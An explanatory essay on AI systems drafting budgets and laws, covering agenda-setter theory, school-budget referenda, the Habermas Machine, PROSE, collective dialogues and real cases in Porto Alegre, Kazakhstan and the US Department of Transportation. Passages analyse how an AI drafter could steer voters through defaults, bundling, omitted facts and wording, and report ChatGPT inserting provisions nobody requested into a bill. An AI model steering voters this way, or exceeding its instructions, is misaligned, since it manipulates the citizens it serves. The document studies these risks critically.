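
Each draft gives two districts about an hour more service, so shortsighted voters approve all three. At the end, every district has far less service than it started with.

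Voters who look ahead also approve the drafts. At the second vote, Centre's residents know that if the draft fails, the drafter can offer it again in the last round, when North and South would pass it and Centre would end with nothing. If it passes now, the last draft will give Centre one hour. South also gains from approval, ending with two hours instead of one. By the same reasoning, both districts approve the first draft, even though it takes away all of South's buses. They could save their service by agreeing to reject every draft, but in the last round the drafter could give Centre a reason to break the agreement by offering it 31 hours instead of 30.

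Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point if every other outcome has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. They call this condition *manipulability*. If it fails, the setter cannot reach its favourite from some starting points. The condition nearly always holds in the standard model when voters decide on three or more issues at once, and also when the setter can move money between groups. When the setter can move money and proposals pass by simple majority, three rounds are enough.

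This gives a setter a reason to *bundle* measures, which means putting several in one text so that voters must accept or reject all of them. Ali and colleagues find that a setter may gain even by adding an issue on which it already has what it wants, because the extra issue creates new ways to assemble a majority. On the single 0 to 100 scale, by contrast, a well-informed drafter would gain nothing from more rounds, because once the default is 80, a majority will refuse anything higher.

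The theorem also depends on a deadline. Other researchers have found that a setter's power shrinks considerably if voters can reopen the question forever. A setter therefore does best with a moderate number of rounds. Budgets have a natural deadline, the start of the budget year. If nobody else could propose a draft, a town that let its drafting system revise the budget after each of several binding votes might give residents less say than a town with a single vote.

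The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Real residents also care about other districts, and many would vote against a plan that left South without a bus. Ali and colleagues do cite studies of the US Congress which found that committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural powers. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that chairs get everything they want.

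### School budgets in Oregon and New York

The best evidence on what a drafter can do with a single draft comes from American school budgets. Oregon school districts needed a referendum to spend above a certain limit. Romer and Rosenthal explain that the law based this limit on the district's spending in 1916, with 6 per cent added for each year since. The limit varied widely between districts, and school officials in the 1970s could not change it. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and a few closed for months after voters repeatedly rejected their budgets.

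In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971. After allowing for family incomes, the share of tax that a typical household paid and the number of pupils per family, they estimated that officials proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher where the default was just too low to keep schools open than where it was just high enough. The margin of error runs from roughly 4 to 25 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the theory.

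They rejected the simplest version of the model, in which the setter knows exactly what voters will accept. Such a setter would never lose a vote, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed their first budget. Another 25 needed a second vote, 13 a third and 4 a fourth. First proposals averaged $957 per pupil, and the researchers estimated that asking for $50 too much would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent.

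Officials also seemed to learn little from losing. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again and 3 raised it. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that officials adjusted to the size of their defeat, though 42 districts are a small sample. Officials may have had a reason not to cut their budgets. In a Michigan district, an identical budget failed and then passed, apparently because more women with school-age children turned out for the second vote. Even so, Oregon's superintendents look more like the cautious drafter who proposes 60 than the one who knows where the median is. A system that predicted votes well could avoid many of their mistakes, and voters would lose some of the protection those mistakes gave them.

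Oregon later changed the default. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose budget failed could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. A change in the rule is a better test than a comparison between districts, which may differ in unmeasured ways. The bus town's default is also last year's budget, so this evidence suggests its residents are fairly well protected. Inflation would weaken that protection, because the same sum buys less service every year.

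Not every setter tries to get as much as possible. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) studied 544 school districts in New York State, 142 of which had their budgets for the 1975–76 school year rejected at the first vote. Large districts behaved more like the setter in the model, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter seemed to want. The researchers had expected officials who want large budgets to gravitate to large districts. Another explanation might be that superintendents in small districts meet voters in daily life. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, also found mixed results. The characteristics of the median voter affected spending, but large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more than voters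 wanted.

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. To predict a result, a researcher has to specify what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, how far ahead voters think and what each side knows. The school studies show that a bad default can raise the budget that officials propose, but not how large the effect would be for a criminal law or a planning rule, where nobody can measure the draft in dollars per pupil.

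### A drafter with no goal of its own

The setter in all of these models has a goal. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools. An AI drafter fits the model if it has a goal of its own or if the people who instruct it do. A council that wanted to cut evening buses could tell the system to find the deepest cut that would pass, and the arithmetic would be the same as for a superintendent who wanted a larger budget. If neither the system nor the people instructing it had such a goal, the drafter would have no reason to push the budget to 80.

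With a default of 20 and a median voter at 50, any draft between 20 and 80 would pass. Even if nobody is trying to exploit the residents, which of those budgets they see might depend on a habit from the model's training, or on the example budget that a clerk pasted into the instructions. If the system leaned slightly towards round numbers or last year's layout, voters would approve those leanings along with everything else. Majority approval shows that most voters prefer the draft to the default, but not that they prefer it to the other drafts the system could have written.

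The order of votes raises the same difficulty. When preferences form a cycle, no order is neutral. Suppose the system puts the three improvements to a vote in alphabetical order. The hospital line beats evening buses, then lower fares beat the hospital line, so the town gets lower fares because they come last alphabetically.

Bundling can also change the outcome without anyone planning it. Suppose most residents would pay £40 a year for the hospital line and £30 to keep the evening buses. They would approve the line and reject the cut in separate votes, but they would approve a single text containing both, because it still leaves them £10 better off. A drafting system might combine the two for an ordinary reason, such as using the money saved in the evening to pay for the morning line. Some bundling is unavoidable because a budget has to balance. Still, someone has to decide whether the evening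 buses or something else should pay for the new line, and the residents see only the result.

What a draft leaves out may matter more than what it combines. Oregon school districts received state aid averaging about $229 per pupil. Ladha and colleagues estimated from spending patterns that voters behaved as though almost none of this money existed. The aid therefore paid for extra spending instead of lower local taxes, and it raised proposed budgets by about 30 per cent. With the aid, nearly every district would have had enough money to keep its schools open after a no vote, so the threat of closure, where it worked, depended partly on voters not knowing about the aid.

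Ladha and colleagues inferred this from budgets and votes. They didn't ask voters what they knew or show that anyone had hidden the aid, and it may just never have been mentioned. A drafting system could cause the same mistake by leaving a government grant out of a six-page summary for lack of space. Residents would then think the town had less money than it did, and might accept unnecessary cuts.

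Wording affects what residents think they are approving. "Simplify the evening timetable" and "end the 11.40 bus" can describe the same change, and a resident who reads only the first may vote for something she would have rejected had she read the second. On the spending scale, she misjudges how far the draft is from her own position, so a draft at 90 can pass as if it were at 80.

Voters who can't study a text often look for clues about who is behind it. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who know less about a new proposal than about the status quo and are unsure what its proposer wants. In his model, voters can learn from credible endorsements and from the cost of getting a measure onto the ballot. A group that spends a million dollars collecting signatures, for example, presumably expects to gain from the result. A draft that an AI system writes in a minute gives voters no such clue. If residents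 don't know who instructed the system, they also don't know whose interests to look for when they read the draft.

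## How can an AI turn citizens' views into a draft?

In the spending example, any bus budget between 20 and 80 would pass, so the budget residents get depends on how the drafting system turns two thousand comments into one draft. The simplest method is to paste the comments into a language model and ask for a draft, but then nobody could say why the model chose one compromise over another. Researchers have built more structured methods that use preference models to look for drafts people would support rather than merely let pass.

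### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI mediator they built at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their reading, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The mediator writes a *group statement*, a text meant to express what the participants could jointly endorse.

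A group usually has five members. Each spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without seeing what the others write. One language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements. A second model, the preference model, predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on that person's opinion. The machine then runs an election using the predicted rankings as ballots.

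The group members then rank several of the resulting statements themselves. Everyone writes a private critique of the winner. The machine uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised winner. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The machine counts ballots by the Schulze method, the pairwise rule that Habermolt later used. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, because the majorities run in a cycle like the one among the town's three bus improvements. The method then compares chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C. Each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory, and the statement with the strongest chains wins. Near-copies of a statement don't split its support under this rule, which is useful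 when one model writes all the candidates and many are alike.

### When the model misreads one resident

Suppose five residents discuss the bus budget and the machine has written three statements. Statement A would fund the hospital line and cut both evening routes. Statement B, the compromise, would fund the hospital line and one evening route. Statement C would fund both evening routes but not the hospital line.

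| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

B beats A by three votes to two because C's supporters prefer B to A. B also beats C by three to two, so it wins, even though only one resident ranks it first. Many ranked elections instead eliminate the option with the fewest first choices. Under that rule, B would be eliminated immediately and A would win.

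Now suppose the fifth resident wrote at length about the hospital and mentioned the evening route in half a sentence. The preference model predicts that she ranks A first, B second and C third. With that ballot, A beats both B and C by three to two and wins the simulated election. The model's only error across the five ballots is that it swapped her first two choices.

Another small mistake would produce a cycle. If the model gets the fifth resident's ranking right but wrongly ranks C above B for one of A's supporters, then B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, all by three to two. Every chain of victories is equally strong, so the Schulze method gives a three-way tie, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule the programmers chose.

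People later rank the statements themselves, so they could still choose B if the machine showed it to them. If the simulated election had already removed B, they would have to ask for the evening route in their critiques and hope that the revision included it.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with a total of 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, they recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

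The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The system, which writes in seconds, did slightly better than motivated amateurs who needed several minutes. None of the human mediators was a professional, so the result doesn't show whether the system would beat an experienced one.

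The critiques seem to have improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might simply have liked a text more after working on it, so in another experiment some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. People ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher.

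Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of the group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. The AI's statements may not account for all of this increase, because groups also seemed to converge in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. In about 60 per cent of rounds, participants reported that their own view had not changed.

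To see how the machine treated minorities, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements raised it to 0.36, more than their share of the group. But people's opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The measure captures only which side a text leans towards, so it couldn't show whether a statement kept the night nurse's reason for wanting the 11.40 bus.

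Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Their conclusions were not binding, and unlike members of a normal assembly, they heard no experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population from 60 to 75 per cent, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

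Shifts in the same direction across many groups could mean that the machine's statements were influencing people. The researchers checked whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no clear link, although the test could have missed a small effect. Either way, a town that drafts this way may change its residents' preferences while measuring them, so the median voter may want something different afterwards.

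### The developers' own assessment

In January 2026, several of the same researchers published a longer assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They are reviewing their own company's system, but they are candid about its weaknesses. They report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. This makes the preference model's mistakes more serious, and the model may make more of them with people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words.

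They suggest letting people see and correct the model's predictions. In the bus example, the fifth resident would see the ranking "A, B, C" next to her name and switch A and B. The system could also ask her a question when a prediction was uncertain, or count several possible rankings for her instead of one best guess.

Tessler and colleagues built the machine on Chinchilla, a fairly small and old language model, yet its preference model did better than a much newer general-purpose one because they had trained it on people's actual rankings. A bigger model therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem, and accuracy depends on whose rankings go into the training. People over 65 were underrepresented in the sample, and a bus budget probably matters to many of them.

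Even perfect predictions help only if at least one candidate statement is good. The original machine prevented exact duplicates but had no other way to make its candidates diverse. If none of them kept an evening route, even a fair election among them could not select a statement that did.

The experiments also provide little evidence about large groups, since nobody tested the machine with more than five opinions at a time. With a thousand, the statement that most people endorse might be short and bland, and no human could easily check it against what everyone wrote. Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. However, this plan could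 lose the concerns of scattered minorities. If a hundred of the thousand residents work nights and the tables are random, most tables will have only one or two of them, and their concern could disappear at the first stage almost everywhere.

According to the assessment, the machine produces proposals that participants can criticise, revise, approve or reject, and it is not meant to make binding policy on its own. The assessment also assumes that people state their opinions honestly, though they may not when money or power is at stake.

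### Several statements within a word limit

When people want incompatible things, a single statement has to leave some of them out or become vague. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead propose a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict one another, each representing a different part of the public. They apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to texts that a language model generates. An ordinary election has a fixed list of candidates, but here any reasonably short text could be a candidate, so no voter could read them all.

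Their method therefore uses a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given text. It also uses the model to produce a text that as many people as possible in a given group would rate at or above a certain level.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, turned this into a tool named PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. PROSE works within a total number of words, whereas the earlier method needed a fixed number of statements and had no control over their length. Suppose the town allows 100 words for its 2,000 residents. Each resident's share is a twentieth of a word, so a 20-word statement uses up the shares of 400 people.

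PROSE first searches for a text that would get the highest rating from enough people to earn a place on the slate. When it finds one, it adds the text, sets aside the people counted toward that number and repeats the search among the rest. If no text has enough supporters at that rating, PROSE repeats the search at a lower one.

If the language model answers perfectly, this procedure guarantees *balanced justified representation*. This means that every resident can be assigned to one statement on the slate, with longer statements getting proportionally more residents, so that no group large enough to justify another text, given its length, has a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if all its members rate that text at or above some level and rate their own assigned statements below it. In the town, however many residents would strongly support the same 20 words about the 11.40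 bus, at most 399 of them can end up with a statement they support less strongly.

Boehmer and colleagues explain why the balance matters with an example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each opinion gives everyone something they fully agree with, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. The balanced rule gives nine-tenths of the words to the majority's opinion.

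Under a more ambitious guarantee, no group large enough to deserve a statement would unanimously prefer another statement to the ones its members have. *Generative Social Choice* shows that this is sometimes impossible, using an example with six people and a slate of three statements.

Language models make mistakes, so Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for them. The model may misjudge a person's rating by a few levels. It may also miss the most popular text, or write something much shorter than the limit, as GPT-4o often did. As these errors grow, the guarantee covers only larger groups and larger losses. In the town, it might protect groups of 600 instead of 400, and only against a loss of more than one level. This protection weakens gradually, whereas in the five-person election one wrong prediction replaced the whole draft. PROSE can run without knowing how large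 the errors are, but a town that doesn't know this can't tell how strong its guarantee is.

The researchers tested PROSE on four sets of texts, taken from drug reviews and an online discussion about improving a city. On all four, its slates did better than those of four simpler methods on both user satisfaction and proportionality. The earlier method had also been piloted with hundreds of participants, producing five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Sorting opinions that people have already written is easier than what a town would need, because residents would also have to recognise their views in the slate and then agree on a budget.

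### From points of agreement to clauses

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that comes closer to producing a legal text. The process produces a policy with separate clauses and ends with a vote on it. It begins with a *collective dialogue*, in which 250 to 300 people read about an issue online, answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Nobody has time to vote on every answer, so a model predicts the missing votes.

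The researchers then use *bridging-based ranking*, which favours answers that do well among people who differ from one another. They divide participants into groups by age, sex, religion, race, education and political party. An answer's score is its level of agreement in the group that likes it least:

score = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where each *a* is the share of one group that agrees. Suppose 90 per cent of younger residents and 40 per cent of older ones want to cut the evening buses. That answer scores 40. An answer that 60 per cent of the young and 58 per cent of the old agree with scores 58 and ranks higher, even though fewer residents support it if the two groups are the same size.

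GPT-4 summarises the highest-scoring answers and writes clauses from them. For each clause, the system finds the participant answer that best supports it and rates how strongly it does so, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies this rating by the answer's bridging score to get the clause's score. For example, a clause instructing AI assistants to link to reputable medical sources had a support rating of 0.8, and the answer behind it had a bridging score of 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48.

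People then take over from GPT-4. The facilitators running the process pick between 7 and 15 of the 30 to 40 clauses it usually produces. Experts comment on the policy, and the facilitators revise it. A second sample of the public suggests changes and gives reasons for and against the policy, and the facilitators revise it again. Finally, a third sample of about 1,000 people reads the policy along with those reasons and votes on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

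Konya and colleagues ran the process three times with people in the United States, as part of an OpenAI programme on public input to AI. Each run produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle a difficult subject. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 in payments to participants.

| Subject of the guidelines | Participants | Overall support | Support in the least favourable group |
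|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | 78% | 72% |

The vaccine policy had the support of at least 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, which is impressive for such a divisive topic in American politics. But the vote did not put the policy into force, and voters had no rival draft to compare it with. The samples were also somewhat unrepresentative. About 7 per cent of participants were Hispanic, against 19 per cent of the US population, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general.

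The facilitators held much of the drafting power. They chose the clauses, the teaching material and the experts, whom they found through their own contacts. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the process. In the medical run, doctors asked for a ranking of scientific sources from most to least trustworthy. The resulting clause won 64 per cent support, the second lowest of the eleven in that policy. This suggests that experts' improvements can reduce public support, although a single clause is weak evidence.

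The choice of groups also affects the ranking. If the town counts agreement by age and district, an answer can score well while nearly every night worker opposes it, because night workers are not one of the groups. Counting them separately would give them nearly a veto, since an answer ranks low if any group opposes it, however small the group is. Konya and colleagues offer a more general formula that can give larger groups more weight.

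They planned to improve the process by using it with AI companies, deadlocked governments and peace negotiators. The method has also influenced proposals for other systems. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues suggest putting a Habermas Machine inside a collective dialogue, where it could help the public set the agenda for a citizens' assembly or a party platform.

### One text or several

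The approval vote in the bus town needs a complete text, and the methods differ in how close they come to supplying one.

| | Habermas Machine | PROSE | Collective dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people contribute | Opinions, rankings and critiques | Any text that expresses their views | Answers, votes and comments on a draft |
| What the model predicts | How each person would rank the candidates | How each person would rate a text | Votes that people had no time to cast |
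| What comes out | One statement | Several statements within a word limit | One policy with separate clauses |
| Who selects the final text | Participants, by ranking | The algorithm | Facilitators |
| Final vote by citizens | A choice between first and revised statement; not binding | None | A sample votes on each clause and on the whole; not binding |

A single consensus text is easier to put to a vote, but it can win support by avoiding the hard choices. Nearly all residents might endorse a statement that the town should be easy to cross by day and safe to cross by night, but the bus company couldn't use it to decide whether to run the 11.40 bus. Most budgets contain issues that someone has to decide without a consensus, and Konya and colleagues admit that their process doesn't directly handle these.

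A slate lets readers see roughly how the town divides. If it has 100 words, it might give 45 to the hospital line, 35 to the evening buses and 20 to lower fares. It doesn't settle what the town should do. Residents could rank three budgets, one for each statement, but the majorities may form a cycle, in which most residents prefer the first budget to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

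None of these experiments produced anything as detailed as a six-page budget. The Habermas Machine wrote a paragraph or so. Konya and colleagues describe their policies as readable guidelines, and expect the process to work poorly for long technical texts or for the definitions and loopholes that laws must address. A person or another AI system would have to turn the agreed text into fares and timetables, and residents who agreed with every word of the text might still dislike the resulting budget.

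### Is a search for consensus deliberation?

Some political theorists object that a machine built to find agreement rests on a misunderstanding of what deliberation is for. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how far it includes people's differing moral views, and what idea of rationality its design assumes.

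Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the Habermas Machine step by step and finds that citizens do very little. They write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. Nobody has to defend an opinion against someone who disagrees, so a person may change her mind without hearing an argument from anyone but the machine. He also thinks that Tessler and colleagues misread Habermas, who asks people to enter a discussion open to agreement but accepts that it may end in disagreement and that any decision stays open to challenge. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine, by contrast, counts as a failure unless it delivers an agreement.

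According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Palomo Hernández and Álvaro Oleart argue more broadly that treating deliberation as a technical problem takes the politics out of it and removes the organisations that stand between citizens and the state. In the bus town, the hospital workers' union might have negotiated for the late bus, but with the machine its members would take part individually, each with a few minutes to write.

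Tessler and colleagues had answered part of this in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement need not express one shared opinion and that people may endorse it because it sets out their disagreement fairly. The 2026 assessment gives the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which could then become the agenda for further discussion. The experiments fit this reply to some extent, since the machine always produced a winning statement even though most groups still had members on both sides after deliberation.

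But Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements that people endorse, so it will describe a disagreement only when it predicts that people would endorse the description. A soothing text about safe travel could therefore beat a blunt one about the 11.40 in the simulated election.

The researchers also defend having people give their views privately. In a meeting, confident speakers dominate and people may hide opinions that their neighbours would dislike, while the machine gives each person's predicted ranking the same weight. Their comparison group offers some support, since people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. But reading five paragraphs is different from arguing in person, and the researchers did not test the machine against a live discussion. They concede that people who never meet lose the chance to build trust and empathy. *Computation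 and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, also accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because, he says, it adds up everyone's predicted agreement and picks the highest total. This criticism seems to be aimed at DeepMind's 2022 predecessor, which could work that way. The 2024 machine counts rankings, so it never compares how strongly two people feel. He also objects that a language model generated the questions and the machine's designers filtered them, though he notes that a town could use the same machine on its own questions.

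His main objection is strongest if a town uses the machine to replace its meetings. Residents could instead argue in person first, then write down their opinions for the machine to draft from. Tessler and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a human facilitator edits the machine's statements before the group sees them. The town would lose some of the speed and low cost that made the machine attractive.

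### Following a comment into the draft

Zaghouani concludes from these criticisms that high endorsement is not enough, and that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a draft represents them. The night nurse should be able to ask what happened to her comment about the 11.40 and get a better answer than "some residents value evening services".

He proposes to divide each draft into short clauses and link every clause to the comments behind it. One program would measure how similar a clause is to each comment. Similar wording doesn't prove influence, so the system would also remove a comment, write the draft again and check whether the clause changed. It would then report a likely source and a confidence level. Residents could look up the comments behind a clause or the clauses their own comment affected.

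Participants who thought a clause misrepresented them could challenge it. Zaghouani suggests three challenges per person in each round, and up to two more for people whose views are rare in the group. Each draft would also need a line listing the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and nothing would go forward until people ratified it.

Zaghouani presents this blueprint as something for others to test. The removal test could be hard to interpret in a town with two thousand comments. If thirty people asked for the 11.40, deleting the nurse's comment would probably leave the draft unchanged, and the system might report that she had no influence when she was one of thirty who did. A language model can also word a draft differently each time it runs, so a clause might change for reasons unrelated to her comment. Removing all thirty comments together and repeating the test several times would give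 a better answer but take more computation.

Konya and colleagues had already built a simpler kind of trace. Their system linked each clause to the participant's answer that best supported it and showed these links to the facilitators, who used them to choose the clauses. The same links could go to residents with their ballots, so that a voter who doubted a clause could read the answer behind it.

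## What has happened where AI has drafted laws?

When governments draft laws with AI, an official usually asks a language model for a draft, staff tidy it up, and the official's colleagues vote on it. These governments have mostly skipped the elaborate methods researchers built for turning residents' views into text. The cases differ in how much the AI wrote and whether the people who approved the text knew AI had been used.

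### Porto Alegre's water meters

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre in southern Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word instruction to draft a bill that would stop the municipal water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. ChatGPT returned eight articles and a statement of reasons. According to an unsigned account on the website of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, which reproduces the exchange, the text went into the council's filing system unchanged.

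The statement of reasons broke off mid-sentence because that version of ChatGPT limited the length of its answers. Rosário did not notice until the council's drafting office told him, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). He then asked ChatGPT for a shorter statement.

Only two of the eight articles did what Rosário had asked. ChatGPT added a duty to report the theft immediately and a 30-day deadline for the department to install a new meter. If the department missed the deadline, the owner would pay no water bills for the time without a meter. Rosário told reporters that this last idea wasn't his, but he liked it and kept it. Another addition worked against his aim by letting the department charge for the new meter if it could prove that the owner had failed to take adequate security measures, and no article defined "adequate".

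The drafting office then fitted the text into a 1987 law. It said it had corrected the spelling and improved the legislative technique, but it also changed the content. It replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", which seems to extend the law to tenants. It also cut an article that would have let the water department issue more detailed rules, perhaps including a definition of adequate security. Press reports that ChatGPT wrote the whole law are therefore slightly wrong, though nearly every policy in it came from Rosário's instruction or ChatGPT's additions.

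The final text from October, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), has the same wording as the office's bill as filed, apart from one drafting mark. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) reported in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that the 36-member council approved the bill unanimously and that it took effect on 23 November. A few days later, Rosário revealed on social media that ChatGPT had written it.

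Until then, Rosário had told neither the other councillors nor the mayor who signed the law. The bill as filed, *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), has ChatGPT's reasons above his name and no mention of the program. He told Jeantet and Savarese that he had kept quiet on purpose, because the council would never have put the bill to a vote if it had known. He may have been wrong. When the council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, found out, he first called the case a dangerous precedent, but he had changed his mind by the time their article appeared the next day.

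Rosário had also picked an easy subject. To Vima described the law as deliberately boring and reported that he expected it to pass without trouble. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how well councillors can judge an AI's draft. It does show that provisions nobody asked for can get through a drafting office and a full council. ChatGPT presumably had no aim of its own regarding water meters, but its draft still included a rule that careless owners should pay.

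American legislators who tried ChatGPT the same year were open about it. Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, introduced a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI and announced that ChatGPT had generated the text. Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, used it for a bill to regulate AI models. He estimated it got him 70 per cent of what he needed, and told Jeantet and Savarese that he favours using ChatGPT to write bills as long as everyone knows it was used. His bill had not reached a vote by the end of November 2023.

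### Kazakhstan's AI-Quryltai

Kazakhstan has gone further by building a drafting system, AI-Quryltai, for its parliament, the Qurultay. In late 2026, deputies presented a bill on children's digital safety as the first they had prepared with the system. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*, the system includes a legal model that draws on more than 800,000 legal acts, and the bill contains over 120 amendments.

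Before the bill was drafted, AI-Quryltai assessed how safe children are online, based on citizens' appeals, the concerns of parents and experts, and practice in other countries. The deputies writing the bill received this assessment. The legal model then helped write the amendments and looked for contradictions with existing law.

The bill would affect most families in the country. Platforms would have to filter what children can see, so that children could open only apps and games that had a label and had been checked by a state body. That body could also have products blocked. Kazpravda.kz's *В Казахстане изменили правила для онлайн-игр и маркетплейсов* adds that children would get identity cards with photographs, as the basis for a digital system that would follow each child until 18.

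Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, says that AI does not determine the content of policy. But Dinara Zakiyeva, the deputy speaker and a co-author of the bill, said the platform helped develop the protective measures themselves, such as the filters and labels. Both could be right if deputies set the aims and the system suggested ways to reach them. Still, whether to warn parents about an app or block it is a policy choice, and a drafting system can easily make that choice while filling in the details.

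According to Smyshlyayeva, deputies reviewed and revised everything the system proposed, with help from lawyers and security experts. Unlike Porto Alegre's councillors, they know that AI helped write the bill. But the only public evidence of the review is statements by two deputies who are promoting the project. Neither has explained which amendments came from the model or how many of its suggestions the deputies rejected, so the public can't judge how much difference the review made.

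The bill is not yet law. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that the government will review it next, while a working group of the Qurultay continues to revise the text. The platform is still in pilot testing.

The Kazakh system's developers want it to cover the whole life of a law, from drafting bills, screening them for corruption risks and predicting who gains and who loses to later studying court decisions to judge how the law had worked. If closely related models did all of this, the checks on a draft would be weak, as they would be in Drexler's architecture if one model filled every role. The developers plan separate modules and leave the final assessment to human specialists.

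### Transport rules in the United States

In the United States, the most ambitious plan is to use AI to write regulations, the detailed rules that government departments issue under laws passed by Congress. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation intended to write its regulations with Google's Gemini. Its rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

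More than a hundred employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which a department announces and explains a new rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the rule itself, which is the only part that binds anybody. Such notices consist largely of explanation, so an AI could write most of the pages without writing the rule.

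The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts to be ready for White House review within 30 days, a process that now takes months or years. According to notes of a meeting, he said that the department didn't need perfect rules or even very good ones: "We want good enough." Staff would proofread the results, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the previous year, including more than 100 lawyers. Quicker drafting gives the remaining staff more text to check and less time for each rule.

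The department had done very little of this when ProPublica published its report. One employee said the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that had not yet been published. Zerzan called his department the first fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two federal technology officials doubted the claim, and one dismissed it as marketing.

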